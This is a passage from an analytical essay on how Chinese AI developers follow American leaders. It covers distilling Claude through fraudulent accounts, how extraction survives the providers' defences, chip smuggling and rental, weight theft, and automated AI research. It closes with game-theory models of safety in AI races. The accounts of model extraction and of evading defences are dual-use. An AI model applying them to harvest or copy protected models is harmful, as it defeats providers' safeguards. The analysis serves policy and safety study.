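On MATH, the smallest student keeps most of the teacher's score. On GPQA it does little better than random guessing among four answers, and on AIME it loses about two-thirds of the teacher's score. A small student can evidently learn a common type of problem well but does poorly on the hardest problems and on questions that need a lot of knowledge. MATH scores alone would therefore greatly overstate how well distillation works.

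The savings in computing power vary just as much. Ho finds that distillation cut pre-training computation several-fold on GPQA, but by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The evidence across many kinds of task is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but distillation was only one of the techniques used to build it. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Ho tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold, but not tenfold.

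Even with distillation, a student model that has to reason well in many settings still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, so its developer needs the chips and software for that. A leader can also limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to chosen customers. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division from distilling other firms' models. One reason, according to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, was that he thought copying Claude could keep narrowing the gap but would hardly ever put ByteDance ahead.

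### The 2026 campaigns and the defences against them

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of copying Claude on a large scale. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that MiniMax was responsible for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on coding tasks that a model carries out by itself. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million, again mostly involving software and other long tasks.

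The September total is about 11 times the February one. Better detection may explain some of the increase, and the two reports don't cover the same companies. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and wants Congress to act against them. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, and Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique.

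Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found that distillation of American models had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). This is the best independent evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't support the accusations of fraud, because a company can describe training on GPT-4's answers without saying how it obtained them.

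The American companies strengthened their defences in the autumn, and Anthropic described its own in October. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for signs of mass data collection. Anthropic also charges for suspicious requests that its model refuses to answer. It says these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue.

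A 90% cut may not be enough. It would leave 18 million of September's 180 million messages, slightly more than in the whole February campaign. A 99% cut would leave 1.8 million. Ho notes that about 4 billion tokens (short pieces of text) are enough to distil R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. On those figures, a campaign could lose 90% of its data and still have enough to copy a model like R1. Hidden reasoning also protects coding less than mathematics. Customers have to receive the programs they pay for, and ChinaTalk points out that a rival can run a program to check that it works and then train on it.

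### Second-hand training materials

Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated tasks with a way to check whether the model succeeded. Specialist companies sell these, along with expert-written data. The leading laboratories pay a premium for the newest environments. ChinaTalk says the sellers often offer them more widely, and far more cheaply, some months later. If a follower can buy the same material for a tenth of the price, it can spend the savings on chips.

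This channel favours followers almost by definition, since only they can wait. But the tenfold discount is only an illustration, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the catch-up comes from such purchases. A leader could also stop the resale by paying for exclusive rights or building the environments itself.

### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the US and the Netherlands block exports of the most advanced chipmaking machines. 80,000 Hours reports that the US makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Chinese companies therefore depend heavily on American chips, which should supply about two-thirds of their computing power by the end of 2027.

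Followers buy some of these chips legally. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards of a kind normally used for games and design, which fall just below the limits in the export rules. Other chips are smuggled. In one case, smugglers replaced the Nvidia labels on top AI chips with those of an invented brand, and their network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips.

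Renting is the largest channel. The rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers and planned to train a model to take home. They carried their training data in suitcases full of hard drives because sending it over the internet could have taken months. *La société chinoise Moonshot AI a « distillé » Fable* reports that a White House official has also accused Moonshot of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training.

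Renting chips helps followers immediately, but it doesn't favour them in Ho's sense, because American companies can rent chips too, and usually more of them. It does weaken a restriction that applies only to Chinese companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the restrictions raise the cost of computing power in China by about 60%, so they work partly as a tax.

Export controls have not stopped Chinese companies from training good models. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains that the controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A company can assemble enough chips for one important model even when the country is short of them, but then it has fewer left for experiments and customers. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* suggests that the controls may do more to limit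 how widely Chinese companies can deploy their models. This matters for the balance of risks because a hacker may need only one copy of a capable model, while a government that wants to automate its army or its research needs millions.

### Stolen weights and open release

Stealing a model's weights favours followers more strongly than any other channel. But a follower that caught up this way would start to fall behind again as soon as the leader improved its model, unless the follower could steal again. Pilz and colleagues list rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups among the possible thieves.

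Open release gives a model's weights to everyone, rather than to one group as theft does, so every other follower can start from that model. The leader benefits least because it already has something better, though it can still study the methods. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), by a commission that advises the US Congress, finds that Chinese companies' open approach has helped them improve their models faster. A company also can't withdraw published weights if they turn out to be dangerous.

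The lag before the public gets a capability therefore depends as much on a few companies' decisions as on technology. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta publicly defended open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Baidu moved the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's example.

### From 16 times the chips to a 13-month lead

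The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has made the most useful attempt to put these channels on one scale. According to ChinaTalk's description, it estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with computing power in the past, that should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Distillation is estimated to close about 6.5 months of that gap, based partly on experiments like the one with R1 and Qwen. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that testers measure.

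The formula for the three developers shows what rate of progress this implies. With *R* = 16 and a lag of 13 months,

*g* = 16^(12/13) ≈ 13,

so effective computing power has to grow about 13-fold a year. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth about three and a quarter months. Distillation's 6.5 months are then equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips, which matches how 80,000 Hours describes the estimate.

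Thirteenfold annual growth is plausible but slightly high by older measures. Pilz and colleagues report that the computation used to train the largest models doubled about every six months from 2010, or fourfold each year. Better algorithms and data would have to supply the remaining factor of 3.2, compared with 2.5 for image recognition. With the lower figure, total growth would be tenfold a year, and a 16-fold advantage would be worth just over 14 months. The growth in spending matters much more. If budgets stopped growing and training became only 3.6 times cheaper each year, the same advantage would be worth 26 months. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put a tenfold advantage at one to two years in November 2025, but at 13-fold annual growth it would be worth 11 months.

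The number of chips is a bigger source of doubt than the growth rate. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States has only five times China's computing power. At 13-fold annual growth, that would produce a lead of seven and a half months, so distillation and all other channels would have to explain only about one month. Much of the difference between five and 16 may come from counting the leading laboratories separately from the rest of each country. Neither number directly measures computing power used for training, because companies also use their chips to serve customers. American companies have more customers, so their advantage in training could be smaller than 16 times.

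Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, makes a proportionally similar estimate. He thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. Anthropic, which has an obvious interest in the answer, says Chinese laboratories have stayed close only because of their talent, loopholes in the export controls and distillation. The evidence suggests that distillation matters, probably narrowing the gap by several months. But the estimate that it accounts for half the gap is rough, because it relies heavily on R1, whose results varied enormously from test to test.

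On the same scale, if Chinese companies had only the chips that China makes, they would have a fiftieth of America's computing power instead of a sixteenth, and America's expected lead before distillation would be about 18 months instead of 13. Imported and rented chips might therefore shorten the lead by about five months, nearly as much as distillation does. This estimate is rough because it mixes yearly chip production with the total computing power that laboratories can use, so it shows only that foreign chips and distillation are of similar importance.

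### Chinese releases in late 2026

Both channels narrowed in the autumn. In August, the Institute for Progress recommended closing gaps in the chip controls and helping companies counter distillation. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that data centres in the region now have spare capacity, which suggests that the rules are working. On 16 November, Washington announced further restrictions on chip sales.

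The clearest effect on a Chinese company so far is at Zhipu, which has reportedly delayed its releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is reportedly having difficulty with American models' hidden reasoning, and it is adapting its software to Huawei's chips. That will be hard because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data quickly, and Huawei's network has less than half the capacity of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

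One reported delay is weak evidence of a general slowdown, since companies often postpone models for other reasons, and Moonshot still released a new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by late November. But the measures would not have to work very well to have a noticeable effect. At three and a quarter months per doubling, Chinese laboratories would fall from six and a half months behind to nine if they lost either 40% of their computing power or somewhat less than half of what they gain from distillation.

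Most of this is not yet visible in released models. Laboratories can still train on the answers they collected before October, and a new training run takes around three months. Models that rely only on answers collected after the new defences will probably not appear before early 2027.

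## Could automated AI research reopen a large lead?

Followers have stayed about half a year behind the frontier while people did most AI research. If AI systems take over that research, the leader could widen its lead, because it gets each new system first and can run more copies of it. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI already speeds up research at the leading laboratories, though probably not yet by enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Even without self-sustaining acceleration, a large lead could return, most likely that of the American laboratories over developers with far fewer chips.

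A laboratory that trains a better model can put many copies of it to work on research, writing code, running experiments and looking for ways to get more capability from the same computation. The laboratory then uses their findings to train its next model, which is a better researcher still. Both the copies and the experiments need chips, so a company with ten times the chips gets more from an equally good model. Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks this could widen the leader's margin within a few years even if every company keeps its present share of computing power.

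### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Under exponential growth, if a follower stays a fixed time behind the leader, the ratio between their effective computing power stays constant. If that power grows 13-fold a year, the leader always has 3.6 times as much as a follower six months behind.

AI that improves AI could make growth faster than exponential. A simple example is

*A*′ = *A*²,

where *A* is capability and *A*′ is how fast it rises. Each doubling of *A* also doubles the percentage growth rate. The solution is *A* = 1/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *T*. If a follower traces the same path *L* years later, the leader is ahead by a factor of

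1 + *L*/(*T* − *t*).

| Time before *T* | Leader's capability | Follower six months behind | Ratio | Ratio to a follower two weeks behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 1.02 |
| 1 year | 1 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.08 |
| 0.1 years (5 weeks) | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 0.02 years (1 week) | 50 | 1.92 | 26 | 2.9 |

The lag in this race stays at six months throughout, but the gap in capability points grows. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that implies each doubling of effective computing power is worth about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If *A* stands for effective computing power, the gap grows from under 3 points one year before *T* to almost 12 points five weeks before it. By May 2026, Epoch's measured gap for open models had grown only from about seven points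 to eight.

A follower with fewer chips would fall further behind even when the lag is measured in months. Suppose two laboratories both start at *A* = 1, but one does research half as fast as the other at any given level of AI. When the leader reaches 10, the follower has reached 1.8, a level the leader passed more than five months earlier.

This model illustrates the mechanism but would make a poor forecast, because it assumes that research never gets harder, no other input runs short and the follower copies nothing. Real growth has to flatten when laboratories run out of chips, electricity, data or improvements to find.

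The gap could then close again. If growth stopped abruptly at *A* = 10, the follower would catch up six months after the leader reached that level, and the leader would have been more than three times as capable as the follower for about five months in total.

### The returns to research

Researchers at Forethought, a British research organisation, have modelled a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without any additional chips. Their key parameter, *r*, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software lets the same chips do the work of twice as many researchers. But the next doubling also takes more work to find. Together, these effects mean that each doubling takes

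2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The next table applies this to a hypothetical race in which the leader's first doubling takes six months and the follower repeats the leader's path six months later. After the leader's first doubling, its software is twice as good as the follower's in every row.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Time for eight doublings | Leader's advantage at the end |
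|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer than the last | 95 months | About 1.2 times |
| 1 | As long as the last | 48 months | 2 times |
| 1.2 | 11% less time than the last | 33 months | About 4 times |
| 2 | 29% less time than the last | 19 months | About 32 times |

The advantage depends on how many doublings fit into six months. Small differences in *r* change it a great deal, and nobody can measure *r* precisely. The equation *A*′ = *A*² is more extreme than any of these rows, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

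Eth and Davidson argued in 2025 that *r* could be high enough for progress to accelerate. A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), estimates the size of the explosion. Besides *r*, the estimate accounts for the initial speed-up from replacing human researchers, how far software is from the best that could exist, and the fact that a thousand researchers working at once get less than a thousand times as much done as one. Davidson and Houlden guess that there is about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

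Compressing even three years of progress into six months could transform a race. Suppose a leader starts six months ahead and speeds up this much while its rival continues at the old pace. After six months, the leader would be three years ahead, measured at the old pace. If the rival then sped up in the same way, it would catch up in about six months, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop it.

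### Compute bottlenecks

The main doubt about these models is whether AI research is limited by thinking rather than by computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In 2024, only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If millions of automated researchers share the same chips, many of their ideas will have to wait to be tested.

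Suppose research effort is the square root of the product of thinking and experiments. A hundredfold increase in thinking, with experiments fixed, then yields only ten times the effort. In the models above, this would halve the effect of *r*, so a value of 2 would produce no acceleration. If every idea needed a fixed amount of experimental computing power, even the tenfold gain would disappear. Whitfill and Wu, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, tried to measure how easily one input can replace the other, but their results were inconclusive.

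A different bottleneck arises if better algorithms pay off only in larger training runs. Gundlach and others found evidence of this in past progress. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula

*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* now stands for training compute. With *T* at 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

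A bottleneck like this would prevent an explosion, but it wouldn't bring followers closer. The ceiling is *T*², so a laboratory with 16 times the training compute has a ceiling 256 times as high. The real effect is surely weaker than in this extreme case, but the compute objection is still a much stronger argument against a sudden acceleration than against a large lead, and a compute bottleneck would make chips even more important.

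Progress could also stall because AI is good at only part of the work. Suppose a model relies on two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI cuts one of them to 0.01 units. The total falls from 2 units to 1.01, so the model becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind, particularly where results are easy to check. A leader could gain a big advantage in programming and mathematics while its advantage elsewhere stayed modest, and a follower could have the same spurt later.

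Revenue also creates a feedback loop, though a slower one. A company with better models earns more and can buy more chips to develop the next generation of models. This already favours the leader, even without automated research, provided the leader sells its models.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three quantities. The first is the return to research, which is essentially the *r* of the Forethought models. The second, *m*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch index. The third, about 6.5, converts better algorithms into points. Acceleration sustains itself if

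*r* × *m* × 6.5 > 1.

They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The threshold for *m* is then 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so to meet the threshold it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive than it was with Opus 4.7.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. In 2026, after the best models had gained 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported working about four times as fast with AI. Growth of 9% per point compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. The engineers probably overestimated the benefit. If they were only twice as fast, the figure would be about 4%.

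The conclusion that feedback is too weak is less certain than it looks from these numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year instead of threefold. That would raise *r* to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, below their 9% estimate of the current figure. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, so if the whole fourfold gain came in the last eight, the recent figure would be about 19%.

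Feedback can widen a lead even below the threshold for an explosion. With *r* at 1 and *m* at 9%, the product is a little under 0.6. Each improvement then leads to further improvements worth about 0.6 times as much, then 0.6² times as much, and so on. The total approaches 2.3 times the original improvement, measured in doublings. A chip advantage that would make the leader's algorithms twice as good without feedback would eventually make them almost five times as good, if the follower copied nothing. This gain would take longer to build up as the product got closer to 1.

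*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the reproduction number from epidemiology to AI development. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. Visible speed is a poor test of whether the number has passed 1, because progress can be fast below that threshold, for example when spending is rising, and can still look ordinary shortly after crossing it.

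### Evidence from the laboratories

The best independent evidence so far comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, using confidential research, interviews and results from unreleased models. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

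The assessment warrants some caution because Anthropic commissioned it and METR published it about two weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing. One company can also speed up without the frontier speeding up. The best available model's score on Epoch's index rose 9.4 points from August 2025 to April 2026, or about 13 points a year, roughly the same pace as in the months before. Anthropic wasn't first on that index, so part of its improvement could have come from catching up. However, the periods covered by the assessment and the index scores overlap only partly, and these scores would not show an acceleration during the summer.

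By OpenAI's own estimates, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks (measured by how long they would take a person) that AI agents completed successfully without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. These estimates are from the company's report of 18 November 2026, described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI warned that researchers may have become better at choosing which tasks to delegate, which would raise these rates even if the agents had not improved.

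The gains were uneven. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of assignments to monitor training runs, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for running models. Use grew much faster than success. In October, the average researcher ran agents for the equivalent of 5.7 working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, this cost $2,400 per researcher per day. Useful research cannot have grown 11-fold too, because some researchers complained of low-quality work that they had to check closely before scaling it up.

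The source of the ideas may matter more. OpenAI's researchers on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. One said that his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. These accounts are weak evidence of full automation, but they show a noticeable change in about two months.

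METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the core stages of training entirely by itself, but found no conclusive evidence of an obstacle that would slow progress over the next year. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews experiments in which AI systems improve themselves and concludes that the experiments do not yet establish that self-improvement reliably accelerates. Some systems got better at producing later improvements, but only in limited settings.

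These results don't rule out a large acceleration soon. In notes on the Cunningham paper, two METR researchers who co-wrote it said that the arguments for a fizzle were plausible but not overwhelming, and that they couldn't exclude an extended and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026). Forecasters were more doubtful in August 2025, when experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) gave 8%. Anthropic's 1.9-fold acceleration, on a different measure, is well short of tripling, but it came about three years before that deadline.

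### Who would fall behind?

Automation is unlikely to help only one company. *2027*, by the blogger therandomarchivist, quotes Google's co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", meaning recursive self-improvement. Two weeks later, Google's chief executive said that AI was already speeding up the company's training and releases. OpenAI and Anthropic report similar changes, so three American companies with large stocks of chips are automating AI research at about the same time. If the second company is only weeks behind, the leader's margin may stay small until growth becomes extremely fast. In the *A*′ = *A*² example, when a company six months behind trails the leader by a factor of 6, a company two weeks behind is still within a factor of 1.4.

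Chinese companies and open-weight developers are in a weaker position because they have fewer chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that an advantage in computing power leads to an advantage in algorithms, which automated AI research then widens. In its favoured scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028 and the lead is still growing. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. The mechanism is sound, but Anthropic is using it to argue for restrictions on its competitors, and the scenario assumes that governments stop most chip smuggling, rental of chips abroad and distillation of American models. If they don't, the lead would be smaller.

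Without distilling a leader's released model, a follower can still benefit by paying to use it as an AI researcher. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories already use American models to speed up their own AI research. A public release can therefore give followers part of the leader's research speed-up, although they still need chips for their experiments.

People also carry ideas between companies when they change jobs. OpenAI's account suggests that this still works well, because people came up with most of the important ideas. If AI agents start making most discoveries, a departing researcher may know only a small part of what a laboratory has found.

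Deliberate pauses could keep the gap small if the leader slows while its followers continue, or keep it from growing if everyone slows together. OpenAI's chief scientist said in September that he hoped the industry would slow down (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reproduced a statement by leading researchers and executives asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Those tools don't exist yet, so AI research may be automated before they are ready.

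### Keeping the best models inside the company

A leader can widen its lead by using a new model for its own research before releasing it. Suppose the model doubles the speed of research, and the leader uses it internally for six weeks. The leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 12 weeks without the model, while its rivals make six weeks of progress, so the gap grows by six weeks. If the model makes research five times as fast, the same delay adds 24 weeks.

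This calculation assumes that rivals get the full benefit as soon as the model comes out. They would get less if they had too few chips or if the leader sold access only to chosen customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The gap would grow each time the leader repeated the delay with a new model. A leader could also keep the model that does its research to itself and release a weaker one to the public.

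If the leader keeps its best model for internal use, followers have a harder time copying it. They cannot query the model to distil it, or rent it for their own research. They also may not know that a new method works, and that knowledge is one of the main reasons they can copy a leader quickly. Theft and staff departures remain possible. Theft would also be more valuable, because a thief with enough chips could use the stolen model to improve itself, and the gap might then stop growing.

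Secrecy also costs the company revenue, which was Paul Christiano's objection to a secretive leader. The lost revenue matters most when a takeoff lasts years. In a takeoff of a few months, a company that already had enough money and chips could afford to wait. The faster its internal models improved research, the more it would gain by waiting.

Outsiders can test only released models, so the most useful warning signs of such a lead would be internal laboratory figures, such as how long each development cycle takes and how much research a new model adds. Companies have a competitive reason to hide these figures. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) says METR reported that Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind its estimate because it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

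## Do more rivals and smaller leads reduce safety?

Economists and philosophers have built several models of how developers in a race choose between caution and winning. Most imply that more rivals make a race more dangerous, and that a developer has less reason to cut corners the further ahead it is. Their results conflict for developers that have fallen behind. In one model, a race is safest when nobody can get ahead.

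### The cost of a narrow lead

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

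In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Even mild enmity can lead a team to take large risks. If a team wins with a probability *s* of avoiding disaster, its expected value is *s*, and if it lets a perfectly safe rival win, it gets 1 − *e*. Once its enmity exceeds 0.1, it would therefore rather win with a 10% risk of disaster than let the safe rival win. Rendall and colleagues fear that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to lag behind a rival.

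Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win instead, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

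The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so its safety is its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/*e*), capped at 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, the winner's AI has a 20% chance of being safe. Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises this to 40%.

One unit of capability in this model is what a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Measured in months, Δ is therefore the lead divided by the time full precautions take. If they take six months, a two-month lead gives Δ = 1/3, and with full enmity the winner's AI is safe only a third of the time. If they take one month, Δ is 2 and the leader can take every precaution without losing the lead. Halving the time precautions take has the same effect on Δ as doubling the lead. Takeoff speed matters in this model only if it changes the lead relative to the time precautions take.

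More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. The chance that the best team leads by more than *x* is (1 − *x*/*μ*)ⁿ, so the average lead is *μ*/(*n* + 1). With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, safety simply equals the lead, and its average is 1/(*n* + 1), or a third for two teams and a sixth for five. This agrees with the general formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the probability of disaster when *μ* is no greater than *e*,

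1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)),

which comes to 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes in its summary of the model that these averages apply before anyone knows who is ahead, when every firm has the same chance of winning. Once the lead is known, the winner's safety is Δ/*e* regardless of how many other teams there are. A third or fourth rival reduces safety only if it narrows the gap between first and second place. If the model is right, forecasters who can measure the leader's margin can ignore the number of competitors.

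### Does it help to know the score?

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), with the same maximum. The table shows the results of their formulas for six races.

| Teams | Enmity *e* | *μ* | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if everyone knows everything |
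|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

In this model, keeping teams from knowing where they stand never increases the risk. A team that doesn't know whether it is ahead is careful because it could ruin a victory it would have won anyway, while a team that knows it is weak has little to lose by being less careful.

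Whether teams should also know each other's capabilities depends on *μ* and *e*. When skill matters much more than risk-taking (*μ* = 4), it is safer for teams to know only their own. With that limited knowledge, only weak teams cut their precautions, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If teams know each other's capabilities, even a strong leader has to cut its precautions when a rival is close. The last two rows also contain an exception to the rule that more teams increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because five teams are less likely to all be weak.

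This result may not justify secrecy in practice, because each team in the model chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. Real laboratories release new AI systems every few months and can change course when a rival does.

### When rivals can respond

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time, up to a top speed of 1. Safety research advances on its own at a speed *g* below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any moment. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's rises.

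In the simplest version, the rate of danger beyond the safe limit is a constant, *λ*. If both firms race instead of keeping to the speed of safety research, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). Both are better off keeping pace with safety research if *λ* is larger than this gain. A firm whose rival will race regardless loses (1 − *g*)*α* in growth by slowing down, which sets a second threshold for *λ*. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, lasting restraint is impossible. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms might both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 1, a race in which both always go at full speed is not stable.

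Greater danger therefore makes restraint easier, provided that the firms recognise it. In the model they know *λ* exactly, which is a strong assumption because real laboratories disagree about how dangerous their systems are.

A lead gives the front-runner a chance to slow down first. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader has just reached the safe limit and is 0.1 units ahead. If it slows to the speed of safety research, the follower races until it catches up. If both firms then keep to the safe speed, the danger never arises. But if the follower keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for only a brief period of safety, and its payoff is 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader keeps racing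 even though its lead would allow it to pause.

Secrecy makes this kind of restraint harder. If a firm can hide new capabilities from its rival, it can build a lead before the rival reacts, so mutual restraint survives only if the delay before the rival finds out is short enough. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a danger of 0.55, Fudenberg and Koh's formula allows a delay of only 0.04 units of time, where one unit is the time a firm at full speed takes to gain one unit of capability. The maximum delay rises to 0.27 at a danger of 0.75 and to 0.87 at a danger of 0.95. A leader that uses its best models internally for months before releasing them could therefore keep both sides racing even if both would prefer to slow down.

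Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), makes the stricter assumption that a firm that stops can never start again. Danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but no earlier than a monopolist would, because a more advanced rival increases the reward for getting further ahead. They may race until disaster if each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, or if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a fanatic who would never stop.

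Even here, faster detection isn't always better. When firms have moderate trust in each other, it can tempt each one to wait for the other to stop first, so neither does. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. But the overall lesson is close to the opposite of Armstrong and colleagues' warning. If firms choose once, knowing where rivals stand mostly tells a leader how much safety it has to give up. If they can respond to each other, which is closer to the real situation, that knowledge also lets them reward restraint and punish any firm that breaks away.

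### How the number of rivals sets the pace

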